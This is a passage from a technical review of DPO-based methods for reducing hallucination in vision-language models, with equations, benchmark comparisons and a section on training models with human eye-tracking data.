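Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, had strong models write a checklist for each image and question. Where a dataset had trustworthy human annotations, the checklist drew on them. Where the annotations were poor, the models worked without them. Every item has a weight $w_k$ from 1 to 3, and a judge model gives the answer a score $s_k$ of 0, 0.5 or 1 on it, taking the median of three attempts. The reward is

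$$r(x, y) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k$$

A preferred answer must meet nearly all the essential items, and a rejected one must clearly fall short on them. This prevents minor merits from making up for a basic error, which can happen when a judge gives a single overall grade.

The checklists raised Qwen3-VL-30B's average accuracy on five sets of preferences from 71.7% to 74.8%, about level with GPT-5.4. On votes from the two public comparison sites, VisionArena and WildVision, the gain was only 1.4 points each. The checklists had a larger effect in training. Yu and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-30B write 32 answers per question and made preference pairs from them in two ways. Training on pairs based only on whether the final answer was right lowered the model's average on three tests of diagrams, charts and reasoning from 81.1% to 75.8%, while training on pairs based on the checklists raised it to 82.7%.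 These tests measure accuracy, not hallucination, but the result is a warning about automatic checks in general, because a check on the final answer alone will reward a response that reaches the right answer through a false description of the picture.

Developers of open models have adopted parts of this approach. Yu and colleagues at Huawei describe DPO as a common step and cite the technical reports on InternVL3.5, MiMo-VL, Keye-VL 1.5 and Qwen3-VL. InternVL's developers built a preference dataset called MMPR, which sorts models' answers by whether the final answer is correct. Huawei's own method uses models to write the checklists and apply them, with human annotations as a reference where good ones exist. But ready-made pairs do not transfer easily to other models. When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B on MMPR with ordinary DPO, it learned slowly, they think because the dataset's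 answers differ from those Qwen3-VL would write. Training first on the preferred answers and then on the pairs worked better.

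## Making preference training depend on the image

Every pair in a multimodal preference dataset comes with an image, but nothing in the DPO loss forces the model to use it. The loss falls whenever the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, and sometimes the model can achieve this from the wording alone. For example, if the rejected descriptions usually mention one object too many, the model can lower the loss by mentioning fewer objects in every description, whatever the image shows.

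Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, express this as an equation. Write the input $x$ as an image $v$ and a question $q$. The model's preference between two answers then splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid v,q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid v,q)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid q)}}_{\text{wording}} + \underbrace{\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l)}_{\text{image}}, \qquad \ell(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid v,q)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid q)}$$

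Here $\ell(y)$ measures how much more likely an answer becomes when the model receives the image as well as the question. DPO can increase the total through the wording part alone. A model trained that way ranks its training pairs correctly but may still describe things that are not in the image.

### Taking the images away

In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens. They trained Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 pairs scored by GPT-4V, then repeated the training with every image removed. The two versions scored similarly on MMHal-Bench, and the one trained without images was, if anything, slightly ahead.

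The result is weaker evidence than it first appears, because training with the images had little effect. It raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6, and the share of Object HalBench descriptions naming an absent object rose from 43.0% to 44.3%, so the images can't have contributed much either way. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. Multimodal reward models also lost little accuracy without their images. Feng and colleagues found that LLaVA's internal representations of intact images largely overlapped with those of copies missing an important part, both before and after DPO.

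### Adding pairs that differ only in the image

Wang and colleagues proposed a repair called mDPO. It adds a second kind of pair, in which the answer stays the same and the image changes. Let $v'$ be a damaged copy of the image, and let $\rho_\theta(y;v)$ be the usual log-ratio of an answer, now with its image written out. For one pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mDPO}} = \underbrace{-\log\sigma\big(\beta[\rho_\theta(y_w;v)-\rho_\theta(y_l;v)]\big)}_{\text{ordinary DPO}}\;\underbrace{-\log\sigma\big(\beta[\rho_\theta(y_w;v)-\rho_\theta(y_w;v')]\big)}_{\text{image term}}\;\underbrace{-\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho_\theta(y_w;v)-\delta\big)}_{\text{anchor}}$$

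The image term of the loss falls only if the better answer gains more probability with the true image than with the damaged one. The answer is the same in both cases, so the model cannot reduce this term by favouring certain wording. Ordinary DPO allows the better answer's probability to fall, which the anchor term discourages. With the default $\delta = 0$, the anchor rewards any increase above the starting probability.

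For example, with $\beta = 0.1$, training might raise the better answer's log-ratio to $+2$ and lower the worse answer's to $-1$ in a model that ignores the image. These values are the same with the original and damaged images. The DPO term falls from 0.69 to $-\log\sigma(0.3) \approx 0.55$, but the image term stays at its starting value of $-\log\sigma(0) \approx 0.69$. If further training lowers the better answer's log-ratio to $-3$ with the damaged image only, the image term drops to $-\log\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.47$. The anchor is $-\log\sigma(0.2) \approx 0.60$ in both cases. If the better answer's log-ratio with the original image were $-1$, the anchor would be 0.74, however low the worse answer's log-ratio was.

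With mDPO, the share of Bunny's descriptions that named an absent object fell to 27.0%. It was 34.3% without the anchor and 40.3% without the image term, so the image term contributed more to the reduction than the anchor did. The largest gain on MMHal-Bench was on questions about things not in the picture. Bunny averaged 0.83 out of 6 on these before training, 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. Each question type has only twelve questions, but a change this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Scores for questions about attributes fell from 3.92 to 3.08. Experts who compared the DPO and mDPO versions judged mDPO's answer to be as good or better on 89% of the questions.

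The damaged image has to be a plausible substitute. Wang and colleagues got their best results with a random crop of less than 20% of the original. An unrelated picture left the rate at 40.7%, probably because the model could tell the two images apart without using any detail.

### Hiding the part that matters

A random crop or mask may miss the part of the picture that supports the answer. If the answer is about a dog and the mask covers the sky, the masked image supports the answer as well as the original. PEA-DPO therefore makes 30 copies of each image, each with a random 9% masked, and uses CLIP to select the copy least similar to the original as the rejected image.

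The version that Feng and colleagues tested also drops the reference model. Let $s(y;v)$ be the average log-probability per token of an answer given an image. The loss for one pair is

$$\max\big(0,\;1.5-[s(y_w;v)-s(y_l;v)]\big)+0.2\,\max\big(0,\;4.5-[s(y_w;v)-s(y_w;v')]\big)$$

Each part reaches zero once its gap meets the target, and the pair stops influencing that part of the training. The target for the image part, a gap of 4.5, is very hard to meet. It requires the true image to make the answer's tokens about 90 times as likely, on a geometric average, as the damaged image does. Many tokens, such as "the", hardly depend on the image, so few pairs probably ever reach the target.

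After this training, LLaVA 1.5-7B named an absent object in 4.3% of its Object HalBench descriptions, down from 53.6%. Its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench fell from 54% to 36%. The 13-billion-parameter version's rate on Object HalBench also fell to 4.3%, from 46.3%.

Not all of this improvement comes from the images. The 22,000 training pairs came from RLAIF-V, the project that checked answers claim by claim, and RLAIF-V's own LLaVA model scored 16.0% and 38% in the same comparison. Feng and colleagues also trained with each half of the loss alone. One half gave an MMHal-Bench rate of 45% and the other 38%, but the paper's labels don't make clear which was which. The image part therefore improved the rate by 2 to 9 points on a test with 96 questions. The choice of damaged image mattered about as much, since random crops gave 42% and black images 41%.

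*Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) works on single words instead of whole images. Its method, UE-DPO, finds the word the model predicts from a blurred image. If the model still scores that word above the correct one when given the clear image, it is not using what the picture contains. UE-DPO then gives the correct word up to 30% more weight in the preferred answer, provided that its score also changes little when the image is blurred. UE-DPO finds the important words automatically, whereas Dense DPO needs people to mark them.

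Training LLaVA 1.5-7B on RLHF-V's human corrections gave a hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench of 48% with UE-DPO and 60% with ordinary DPO. With RLAIF-V's pairs, the rates were almost the same, at 37% for UE-DPO and 38% for ordinary DPO.

### Easy pairs dominate training

A dataset can also contain too many pairs whose better answer is obvious. Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, sorted held-out pairs by difficulty and tracked the model's margin between the better and worse answers during training. The margin grew fastest on the easiest quarter and stayed lowest on the hardest. They blame this imbalance for DPO's damage to general abilities. On GQA, a test of visual reasoning, ordinary DPO lowered LLaVA 1.5-7B's accuracy from 62.0% to 45.3%.

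DA-DPO estimates difficulty in two ways. It measures how much better the preferred answer matches the image according to CLIP, and how much more likely a multimodal model finds it. A small gap means a hard pair. The method converts both gaps to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them into a number $g$, giving more influence to whichever measure more often identifies the preferred answer. It then replaces $\beta$ with

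$$\beta_{\text{pair}} = \beta\,(1+g)$$

The easiest pairs thus get twice the $\beta$ of the hardest. MM-DPO also raises $\beta$ for clear-cut pairs, but to give them more weight, whereas Qiu and colleagues want to give them less. Raising $\beta$ can have either effect, depending on the stage of training. The strength of a pair's push on the model is $\beta_{\text{pair}}\,\sigma(-\beta_{\text{pair}}\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two log-ratios. With $\beta = 0.2$, the push starts at 0.20 for the easiest pair and 0.10 for the hardest. Once $\Delta$ reaches 10, the pushes are 0.007 and 0.024 respectively. The model therefore learns quickly from an easy pair, which then has little further effect.

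This recovered most of the lost ability, with GQA accuracy returning to 59.8%. It also reduced hallucination on AMBER, which has 1,004 images with detailed object labels. AMBER's hallucination rate, the share of descriptions that name an absent object, was 36.4% before training, 35.7% after ordinary DPO and 28.0% after DA-DPO.

Qiu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 10,000 human choices from LLaVA-RLHF. Weighting by difficulty (DA-DPO) helped with human data too, but only on some tests. On Object HalBench, the share of descriptions naming an absent object was 54.7% before training, 58.3% after ordinary DPO and 48.0% after DA-DPO. On MMHal-Bench, the hallucination rate was 57% before training, 57% after ordinary DPO and 59% after DA-DPO.

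Deleting easy pairs worked less well, and in some of the hardest pairs the "rejected" answer is actually correct. When separate models were trained on each quarter of the data, the model trained on the quarter rated hardest by CLIP did much better on Object HalBench than the one trained on the easiest quarter (41.3% against 52.7%). Sorting the pairs by the multimodal model's probabilities produced no such pattern, so these difficulty scores are rough estimates.

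### Answers the model would never write

A preferred answer can be accurate and well matched to the image but still teach the model very little, because the model did not write it. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* attributes this to the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The penalty is very large when the model starts writing an answer that the reference model would almost never write. If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, the model cannot learn it.

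Real models give every text some probability, so the practical problem is how quickly DPO reduces a pair's weight in the gradient. Suppose training raises the average log-probability of a 100-token correction from $-3$ to $-2.6$ per token, making the log-ratio $+40$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the rejected answer unchanged, the margin is 4 and the pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.02. The pair now has little effect on training, although the model is still very unlikely to write the correction.

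The paper checked this on 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily revised. DPO barely changed their average log-probability. OPA-DPO, the paper's remedy, raised it considerably. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers questions about images.
2. GPT-4V corrects the false sentences with as few changes as possible.
3. The model learns the corrected answers, together with good answers from RLAIF-V's data, by supervised fine-tuning.
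4. DPO starts from the fine-tuned model, which also serves as the new reference.

On-policy data normally means answers sampled from the model being trained. OPA-DPO instead changes the model until it could plausibly generate the outside answers itself.

With 4,800 examples, the full method cut LLaVA 1.5-7B's hallucination rate on AMBER from 34.7% to 11.6%. Fine-tuning alone reduced it to 23.2%, and the preference stage alone to 22.6%. The full method trains for longer, but the fine-tuning also seems to make the preference stage more effective. If the two stages worked independently, their relative reductions would multiply to give a rate of about 15%, higher than the measured 11.6%. For the 13B model, the same calculation gives 18.5%, and the measured rate was 12.8%.

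OPA-DPO includes mDPO's anchor and an image term of its own, which masks 30% of the pixels. Without the image term, 15.7% of the 7B model's descriptions got stuck repeating a phrase, compared with 0.6% for the full method.

#### Stopping at the first false sentence

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, use answers that really do come from the model. They observed that invented objects become more common towards the end of a caption. When they removed invented objects from the second sentence, the model also made fewer mistakes in the sentences that followed. Their method, SENTINEL, builds its pairs one sentence at a time:

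1. The model writes several candidates for the next sentence of a description.
2. A program lists the objects in each candidate, and two object detectors search the image for them.
3. An object counts as real if both detectors find it and as hallucinated if neither does. The program ignores objects on which they disagree.
4. A sentence with only real objects and a sentence with a hallucinated one form a preference pair.
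5. The good sentence joins the description, and the process repeats.

The preferred sentence must also mention something from the text so far, because unconnected sentences made the results worse. DPO then trains the model on the two sentences, with the image, the question and the earlier sentences as input. Peng and colleagues report about 92% less hallucination on Object HalBench and 65% less on AMBER, with no loss on two tests of general question answering. The detectors check only whether objects exist, so the method does not directly teach the model about colours or positions.

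#### When the model neglects the earlier text

Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, took SENTINEL's data and asked whether the model makes use of the earlier sentences, which serve as a partial caption of the image. Let $c$ be this caption and let $S(v,q,c)$ be the margin inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. They define the contextual preference gain as

$$\text{CPG} = S(v,q,c)-S(v,q,\varnothing)$$

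where $\varnothing$ means that the caption is missing. A positive value means that the caption strengthens the model's preference for the true sentence. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the values clustered near zero after DPO and after two variants of it. Models with a higher gain also hallucinated less, although a correlation across a few models can't show that one caused the other.

Their remedy, context-calibrated DPO, adds two terms to the loss:

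$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(v,q,c)-\lambda_c\log\sigma(\text{CPG})+\lambda_u\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(v,q,\varnothing)$$

The middle term increases the gain. The last term keeps the model preferring the true sentence when the caption is absent. Otherwise, the model could increase the gain just by getting worse at this. The method needed both additions, because with only the middle term, results were no better than SENTINEL's or slightly worse.

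The share of descriptions with a hallucination on Object HalBench fell from 5.9% with SENTINEL to 4.8% for LLaVA 1.5-7B, and from 2.5% to 1.6% for Qwen2-VL-2B. The drop for Qwen2-VL is 36% in relative terms, but about one description in a hundred in absolute terms. Dropping the earlier sentences from ordinary DPO had a much larger effect, giving rates of 27.4% for LLaVA and 6.0% for Qwen2-VL.

The main experiments remove a caption, so they provide little evidence about whether models neglect the image itself. Ko and colleagues also tried removing the image. The Object HalBench rate again improved to 1.6%, but the AMBER rate was 18.2%, slightly worse than SENTINEL's 17.5%. Ko and colleagues suggest that the image is too important to be the part removed. That conflicts with the results of mDPO and PEA-DPO, which damage the image but leave some of it visible. But adding noise to the image did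 no better than removing it, so partial damage alone does not explain the difference.

### Results on newer base models

Most of these results come from LLaVA 1.5, a 2023 model that hallucinates a great deal. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on three base models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The paper's own method, OPPO, extends the image pairs to three views by using the original image, a version that magnifies the region the model attends to, and a noisy copy. The model is trained so that the good answer is most likely with the magnified view, less likely with the original, and least likely with the noisy copy.

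The table gives AMBER hallucination rates and coverage in per cent. The two Qwen2.5-VL-7B rows come from Zou and colleagues. Training data differ, so rows for different methods are not directly comparable.

| Method | Base model | Before | Ordinary DPO | With the repair | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDPO | Bunny-3B | 64.9 | 58.9 | 37.7 | 75.6 → 67.4 |
| mDPO | LLaVA 1.5-7B | 34.7 | 34.5 | 24.5 | 51.8 → 52.4 |
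| mDPO | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.1 | 20.5 | 20.8 | 54.6 → 54.7 |
| OPPO | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.1 | 20.5 | 19.2 | 54.6 → 55.8 |
| PEA-DPO | LLaVA 1.5-7B | 36.4 | not given | 10.3 | 51.0 → 46.7 |
| UE-DPO | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 44.4 | 22.6 | 14.7 | not given |
| DA-DPO | LLaVA 1.5-7B | 36.4 | 35.7 | 28.0 | 51.0 → 57.4 |
| DA-DPO | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 70.4 | 59.0 | 51.8 | 74.8 → 64.1 |
| OPA-DPO | LLaVA 1.5-7B | 34.7 | not given | 11.6 | 51.6 → 47.9 |
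| Context-calibrated DPO | Qwen2-VL-2B | 35.5 | 39.9 | 16.1 | not given |

On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mDPO was no better than ordinary DPO, and neither had much effect. This may be because a stronger model has fewer errors to remove, or because the pairs suited it badly, since many came from RLAIF-V, whose answers other models wrote. But UE-DPO lowered the MMHal-Bench hallucination rate of the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 49% to 41%, even though it used RLHF-V's corrections, which were also to another model's answers. Ordinary DPO raised the rate slightly, to 52%.

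The comparison across base models is also flawed. Zou and colleagues say they re-evaluated every method in the same pipeline, but most of their mDPO figures for LLaVA 1.5 are identical to those in the original mDPO paper, which used different training data. The results for Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT-8B are more informative. On LLaVA-NeXT, mDPO cut the AMBER rate from 49.7% to 28.6%, while ordinary DPO cut it only to 38.3%.

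UE-DPO, DA-DPO, SENTINEL and context-calibrated DPO therefore have some supporting evidence from models newer than LLaVA 1.5. PEA-DPO and OPA-DPO have none, since their experiments used only LLaVA 1.5. None of these experiments used a model newer than Qwen2.5-VL, from early 2025, or one with more than 13 billion parameters.

### Fewer errors or fewer details

Some of the improvement came from descriptions that covered less of the image. Coverage fell by about 4 points when LLaVA 1.5-7B was trained with PEA-DPO or OPA-DPO, and by 8 points when Bunny was trained with mDPO. The drop with OPA-DPO came from the preference stage, because fine-tuning alone had raised coverage slightly, to 52.8%. After training with DA-DPO, LLaVA 1.5-7B mentioned more objects than before, but LLaVA-OneVision mentioned far fewer.

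AMBER's hallucination rate can make a cautious model look much better than a thorough one. Feng and colleagues found an absent object in 75.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's descriptions, against 10.3% for their own 7B model. But Gemini also mentioned more of the labelled objects, 78.0% against 46.7%. They argue that PEA-DPO does more than shorten answers, because its recall on Object HalBench was 52.3%, compared with 43.3% for OPA-DPO. But they don't report LLaVA's recall before training, so the comparison can't show whether training made its descriptions less detailed.

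Answers with fewer details can still match preferences better. On LLaVA-Bench, PEA-DPO raised LLaVA 1.5-7B's score from 82.3 to 86.5. DA-DPO raised the same model's score from 63.8 to 75.4 under a different judging set-up. However, it lowered LLaVA-OneVision's score from 80.0 to 73.7, even though that model hallucinated less after training.

Accuracy fell most on reading text in images. On KIE-HVQA, which tests this skill, Zou and colleagues measured an accuracy of 43.5% before preference training, 29.0% after DPO, 27.8% after mDPO and 31.6% after OPPO. Adding image pairs did not prevent the loss. The researchers suspect that the training weakened the model's ability to follow the test's long instructions.

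## Training on where people look

People look at the parts of a picture they need to answer a question. Someone comparing two lines in a chart may look at the legend, follow one line to a point, check the axis, and then do the same for the other line. Unlike a preference between two answers, a recording of these eye movements shows how the person reached an answer. It also indicates which parts of the image mattered, something PEA-DPO had to estimate with CLIP.

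Researchers have used gaze data in training as an extra input, as a target for the model's attention, and as a guide for writing example answers. Only one of the studies below counted hallucinations directly, and its result is uncertain.

### From eye movements to a training target

An eye tracker estimates where a person is looking many times a second. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (Sarch, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) used one that took 1,000 readings a second while a chin rest kept the participant's head still. Software groups the readings into fixations, periods of about a fifth of a second when the eye rests on one spot. Between fixations the eye makes fast jumps called saccades. Each fixation has a position, a start time and a duration.

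Eye-tracking readings are noisy. Blinks and head movements spoil some of them. The tracker's estimates also drift, so Sarch and colleagues corrected for this every 10 to 20 questions. *ChartGaze* (Salamatian, Abaskohi and colleagues, 2025) recorded where students looked while they answered yes-or-no questions about charts. The average error in gaze position was 0.42 degrees, or about 17 pixels, which is enough to confuse two neighbouring points on a crowded chart.

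The equipment and supervised sessions needed to record gaze keep the datasets small, and they probably cost much more than paying participants. Salamatian and colleagues collected 4,638 gaze maps for under $450 in participant payments, because they paid 21 students at most $21 each and another 11 volunteered. Sarch and colleagues paid $20 an hour and collected 7,109 recordings from 58 people, while MM-RLHF has 120,000 preference pairs.

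Gaze recordings also raise privacy concerns. Salamatian and colleagues stored the data on encrypted devices and removed identifying details before training. Both teams had approval from an ethics board and let participants withdraw at any time.

To train on fixations, researchers usually turn them into a heatmap. They blur each fixation into a soft spot, add the spots together and scale the total to one. Adding up the heat within each patch of the image gives $H_i$, the share of the person's gaze that fell on patch $i$. This is comparable to the attention weight $A_i$ that the model gives patch $i$ when it combines information from the patches, since these weights also add up to one.

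### Gaze as an input: Voila-A

A user wearing smart glasses in a shop might ask, "Which one is better for making dumplings?" The camera captures a whole shelf of vegetables, and only the user's gaze shows which ones the question is about. *Voila-A* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2024) presents a model for such questions that takes the user's gaze as input along with the image and the words.

Yan and colleagues had 548 minutes of gaze recordings from 21 people, too little to train on, so they used mouse movements as a substitute. In a dataset called Localized Narratives, annotators had described 849,000 images aloud while moving a mouse over whatever they were describing. Yan and colleagues kept about every 25th point of these traces, because at that rate the average heatmap was closest to one made from real gaze. GPT-4 then turned the descriptions into 70,000 training questions about 20,000 images.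 Each question came in two forms, one that named the object and one that used a word like "it" and relied on the trace to show which object it meant.

In the later conference version, Yan, Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 between gaze and mouse data. But for that comparison, annotators repeated a question aloud and clicked where they were looking, rather than describing a whole image while moving the mouse. Salamatian and colleagues cite an earlier study in which mouse data from 90 people could not match eye-tracking data from 15. The two findings are compatible, because a rough location is enough to tell which object "it" refers to but not to identify one point on a chart.

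#### Adding gaze to the attention calculation

The attention weight of a patch depends on how well its key, a vector $k_i$ that describes the patch, matches a query vector $q$. Voila-A adds gaze information to the key:

$$A_i \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{q^\top k_i'}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad k_i' = k_i + \tanh(g)\,W_G\,h_i$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vectors, $h_i$ is a vector computed from the heatmap at patch $i$, and $W_G$ is a trainable matrix. The trainable number $g$ is a gate that lets the gaze information in gradually. Gaze therefore directly changes how much the model takes from each patch, but not the content it takes. Training uses the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss. Yan and colleagues trained only the new gaze layers at first, then more of the model, so that the new layers would not disrupt what the model had already learned.

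#### Better answers to vague questions

The work started from Otter, an existing model. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers in both orders, because it tends to favour one position. A reward model trained on human feedback scored the answers separately. The baseline in the table is Otter answering questions that use "it" without any gaze information.

| Model | Question | Wins against baseline | Reward score |
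|---|---|---|---|
| Otter | says "it" | baseline | −1.91 |
| Voila-A, with gaze | says "it" | 41% | −0.79 |
| Otter | names the object | 51% | 0.02 |
| Voila-A, with gaze | names the object | 62% | 0.14 |

Gaze closed a little more than half of the gap in reward score between vague and explicit questions. Naming the object raised the score more than gaze did, even for the model without gaze. The win rates are hard to interpret on their own because GPT-4 could also declare a tie, and the paper's table doesn't report how often it did.

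A heatmap was also the best of the four ways Yan and colleagues tried to give the model gaze data. The model's win rate on vague questions was only 19% when it received gaze positions as a series of tokens, and 36% when it received a crop of the region the person had looked at.

Other models judged how well the answers fit people's preferences, and the paper reports no hallucination rate. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that Voila-A occasionally hallucinates and suggest that it had too few training examples and combined visual and language information imperfectly. The training data may also have contributed. GPT-4 wrote the answers from text descriptions without seeing the images, as it had for LLaVA, and a filter removed answers such as "I don't know" because they scored badly with a reward model. Voila-A therefore had little opportunity to learn when to decline to answer.

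Voila-A also beat Otter on questions from people wearing gaze-tracking glasses. The preprint used 100 questions and the conference version used 200, about 18% of those collected. The researchers kept a question only if it matched the person's gaze, so the test measures how useful gaze is when it points to the right object, but not how often it does.

### Gaze as a target for attention: Gaze-VLM

A model that needs gaze as an input works only for users with an eye tracker. *Gaze-VLM* (Pani and Yang, 2025) uses gaze only during training. Its model takes video from a head-mounted camera and describes what the wearer is doing or about to do.

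The data comes from Ego4D, a public collection of such video. The part with gaze recordings covers about 33 hours and 80 people. Pani and Yang took one frame per second and had GPT-4V describe each frame, and two people checked the quality. A sequence stayed in the dataset if at least 80% of its descriptions had no obvious fault, so some errors probably remained.

To make the heatmaps, Pani and Yang combined the gaze points from the 200 milliseconds before each frame. Because the camera moves with the wearer's head, they used a program that tracks the motion of pixels to shift earlier points to their new positions. They dropped the earlier points if the view had changed too much.

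They placed new attention layers between the vision encoder and the language model. The training loss adds a penalty to ordinary supervised fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda \sum_t \sum_i A_{t,i}\log\frac{A_{t,i}}{H_{t,i}}$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's attention and human gaze in frame $t$. Suppose an image has four patches and the person's gaze is split 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. A model that attends equally to all four has a divergence of 0.43. If its attention shifts to 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, the divergence drops to 0.05. The penalty grows quickly when the model attends to a patch that the person ignored.

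#### Closer descriptions of video

Pani and Yang scored each output by how similar its meaning was to GPT-4V's description, with 1 as a perfect match. For predictions of the next two seconds, the penalty raised OpenFlamingo's score from 0.65 to 0.75. Four other models improved by similar amounts. With the new layers but no penalty, OpenFlamingo scored 0.63, so the layers alone do not explain the gain. The best value of $\lambda$ was 100, and raising it to 1,000 lowered the score to 0.74. Forcing attention to match gaze too closely may stop the model from using relevant parts of the scene that the person did not look at.

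The result depended heavily on how the heatmaps were made. With a single gaze point per frame, OpenFlamingo scored no better than without gaze. Pani and Yang suggest that single points are often noisy because some fall during a saccade. The difference is still surprisingly large, since the points combined in the other heatmaps span only about the duration of one fixation and should often fall close together.

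Gaze also helped much less with still images, where the score rose from 0.69 to 0.70. Most work on hallucination concerns still images, so the large gains on video may not carry over to it.

Human gaze recordings may not be necessary. On another Ego4D test, Pani and Yang trained the model with heatmaps from a program that predicts where people will look. This raised the model's precision from 22.1 to 25.0 when predicting which object the person would use next.

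#### The hallucination check

Pani and Yang also ran a blind human check on 200 examples from their test set. One evaluator saw the video context and both models' outputs in random order, and marked any output that mentioned objects or actions clearly absent from the scene or unrelated to it. The evaluator found hallucinations in 41 of the base model's outputs (20.5%) and 28 of the gaze-trained model's (14%).

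This is encouraging but weak evidence. If the two sets of outputs are treated as independent samples, the 6.5-point difference has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it could be due to chance. Another evaluator might also have judged some outputs differently. The paper does not specify whether the outputs described current or future actions, and wrongly predicting the future is a different kind of error from describing an object that isn't there.

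Pani and Yang say they used their own test because standard hallucination benchmarks have no gaze data. But their finished model takes ordinary images, so the missing gaze data would not prevent testing it on them. The bigger obstacle is probably that they trained the model to describe first-person video, not to answer general questions.

#### The same idea for charts

Salamatian and colleagues also trained attention to match gaze, but penalised the squared difference between the two maps and gave more weight to the places people looked at most. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions about charts rose by 1.2 to 2.6 points for three models, compared with fine-tuning on the same questions without gaze. ChartGemma, already trained on more than 120,000 charts, gained 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Gaze helped most when data was scarce. InternVL2-8B gained 3.9 points when trained on a quarter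 of the examples.

The gaze-trained model relied more on the places people had looked at. Masking those places lowered InternVL2-8B's accuracy by 8.0 points with gaze training and by 5.2 points without it.

Attention that matches gaze more closely does not always produce better answers. When Salamatian and colleagues doubled the blur in the gaze heatmaps used to train TinyLLaVA, a small model, the correlation between attention and gaze rose from 0.39 to 0.49, but accuracy fell from 63.8% to 61.5%, below the model's accuracy without gaze training. The model had learned to spread its attention over large areas, which matched the blurred heatmaps but did not help it find the relevant details.

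### Gaze as a guide to reasoning

Sarch and colleagues wanted to know how closely a model should follow human gaze. Their participants answered 2,312 questions about charts, 2,652 counting questions and 2,145 questions that required finding something in a detailed image. They could zoom in and mark objects they had already counted. The researchers trained on 6,411 of the recordings and kept 698 for testing.

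Their models write out their reasoning and give image coordinates for the evidence as they go. A step might state that a person is wearing a yellow shirt and give that person's coordinates. A larger model, Qwen3.5-122B, wrote the training examples from the image, the question and a list of the participant's fixations, without being given the correct answer. It made 25 attempts for each recording, and automatic checks removed those with wrong answers, contradictions or too much repetition.

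The researchers varied the instructions to the larger model:

- **Every fixation:** write a reasoning step for each place the person looked.
- **Selected fixations:** choose the useful fixations, but point nowhere else.
- **Gaze as a prior:** treat the fixations as hints about where to look, ignore any that do not help, and point elsewhere if the image calls for it.
- **No gaze:** work from the image and question alone.

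They also made training examples directly from the raw fixations and what participants had said aloud, without having the larger model write the reasoning.

They then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on each set of examples and followed this with reinforcement learning on more than 100,000 other questions without gaze data. The answer determined 95% of the reward, and the format determined the other 5%. A count off by one earned half the accuracy points, and a count off by two earned a quarter.

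#### Measuring agreement with human gaze

To compare a model's points with human fixations, Sarch and colleagues blurred the points into a density map $q$ and calculated

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log_2\frac{q(h_j)}{u}$$

where $h_1,\dots,h_M$ are the person's fixations and $u$ is the density if the points were spread evenly over the image. Alignment of 0 means that the model's points predict the fixations no better than an even spread. Alignment of 1 means that the map is typically twice as dense as an even spread where the person looked. Half of the human fixations, used to predict the other half, scored 1.97.

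The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks for charts, counting and visual search, with alignment in brackets. Before any of this training, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 55.5% (0.46).

| Training examples | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gaze and speech | 50.2% (0.96) | 63.3% (1.02) |
| Every fixation | 55.9% (1.04) | 65.3% (1.03) |
| Every fixation, from another image | 55.8% (0.01) | not tested |
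| Selected fixations | 62.8% (0.82) | 67.3% (0.99) |
| Gaze as a prior | 65.3% (0.84) | 68.8% (1.15) |
| No gaze | 64.2% (0.71) | 68.8% (0.99) |

#### Why the prior beat imitation

The model fine-tuned on every fixation pointed closer to where people looked than the model that used gaze as a prior, but it was 9.4 points less accurate. It was no more accurate than a model trained on fixations from other images. Fine-tuning on raw gaze and speech made Qwen3-VL-8B worse than it was before.

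One reason is that people often look back at something because it is easier than remembering it. A model has no such need, because the whole image stays in its input. If every look becomes a reasoning step, the model learns to check the same things repeatedly. Sarch and colleagues found that the model trained on every fixation re-examined earlier observations much more often than the original model, which often led to confusion and loops.

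A person may also use something without looking straight at it, so the fixations can leave out relevant evidence. Using them as a prior lets the larger model add that evidence. The researchers also instruct the larger model to trust the image when the fixations conflict with it, which limits the damage from noisy recordings. With fixations from another image, accuracy was 63.4% when they were used as a prior and 55.8% when the larger model had to explain every fixation.

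The larger model wrote the examples for "every fixation" and "selected fixations" in three stages but wrote those for the prior in one, so some of the prior's advantage could come from the simpler procedure. The gain of 6.9 points from selecting fixations is more reliable because both fixation conditions used the same procedure. Among these three conditions, Gemma 3 4B and MiMo-VL-7B also did best with the prior and worst with every fixation.

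#### What gaze added

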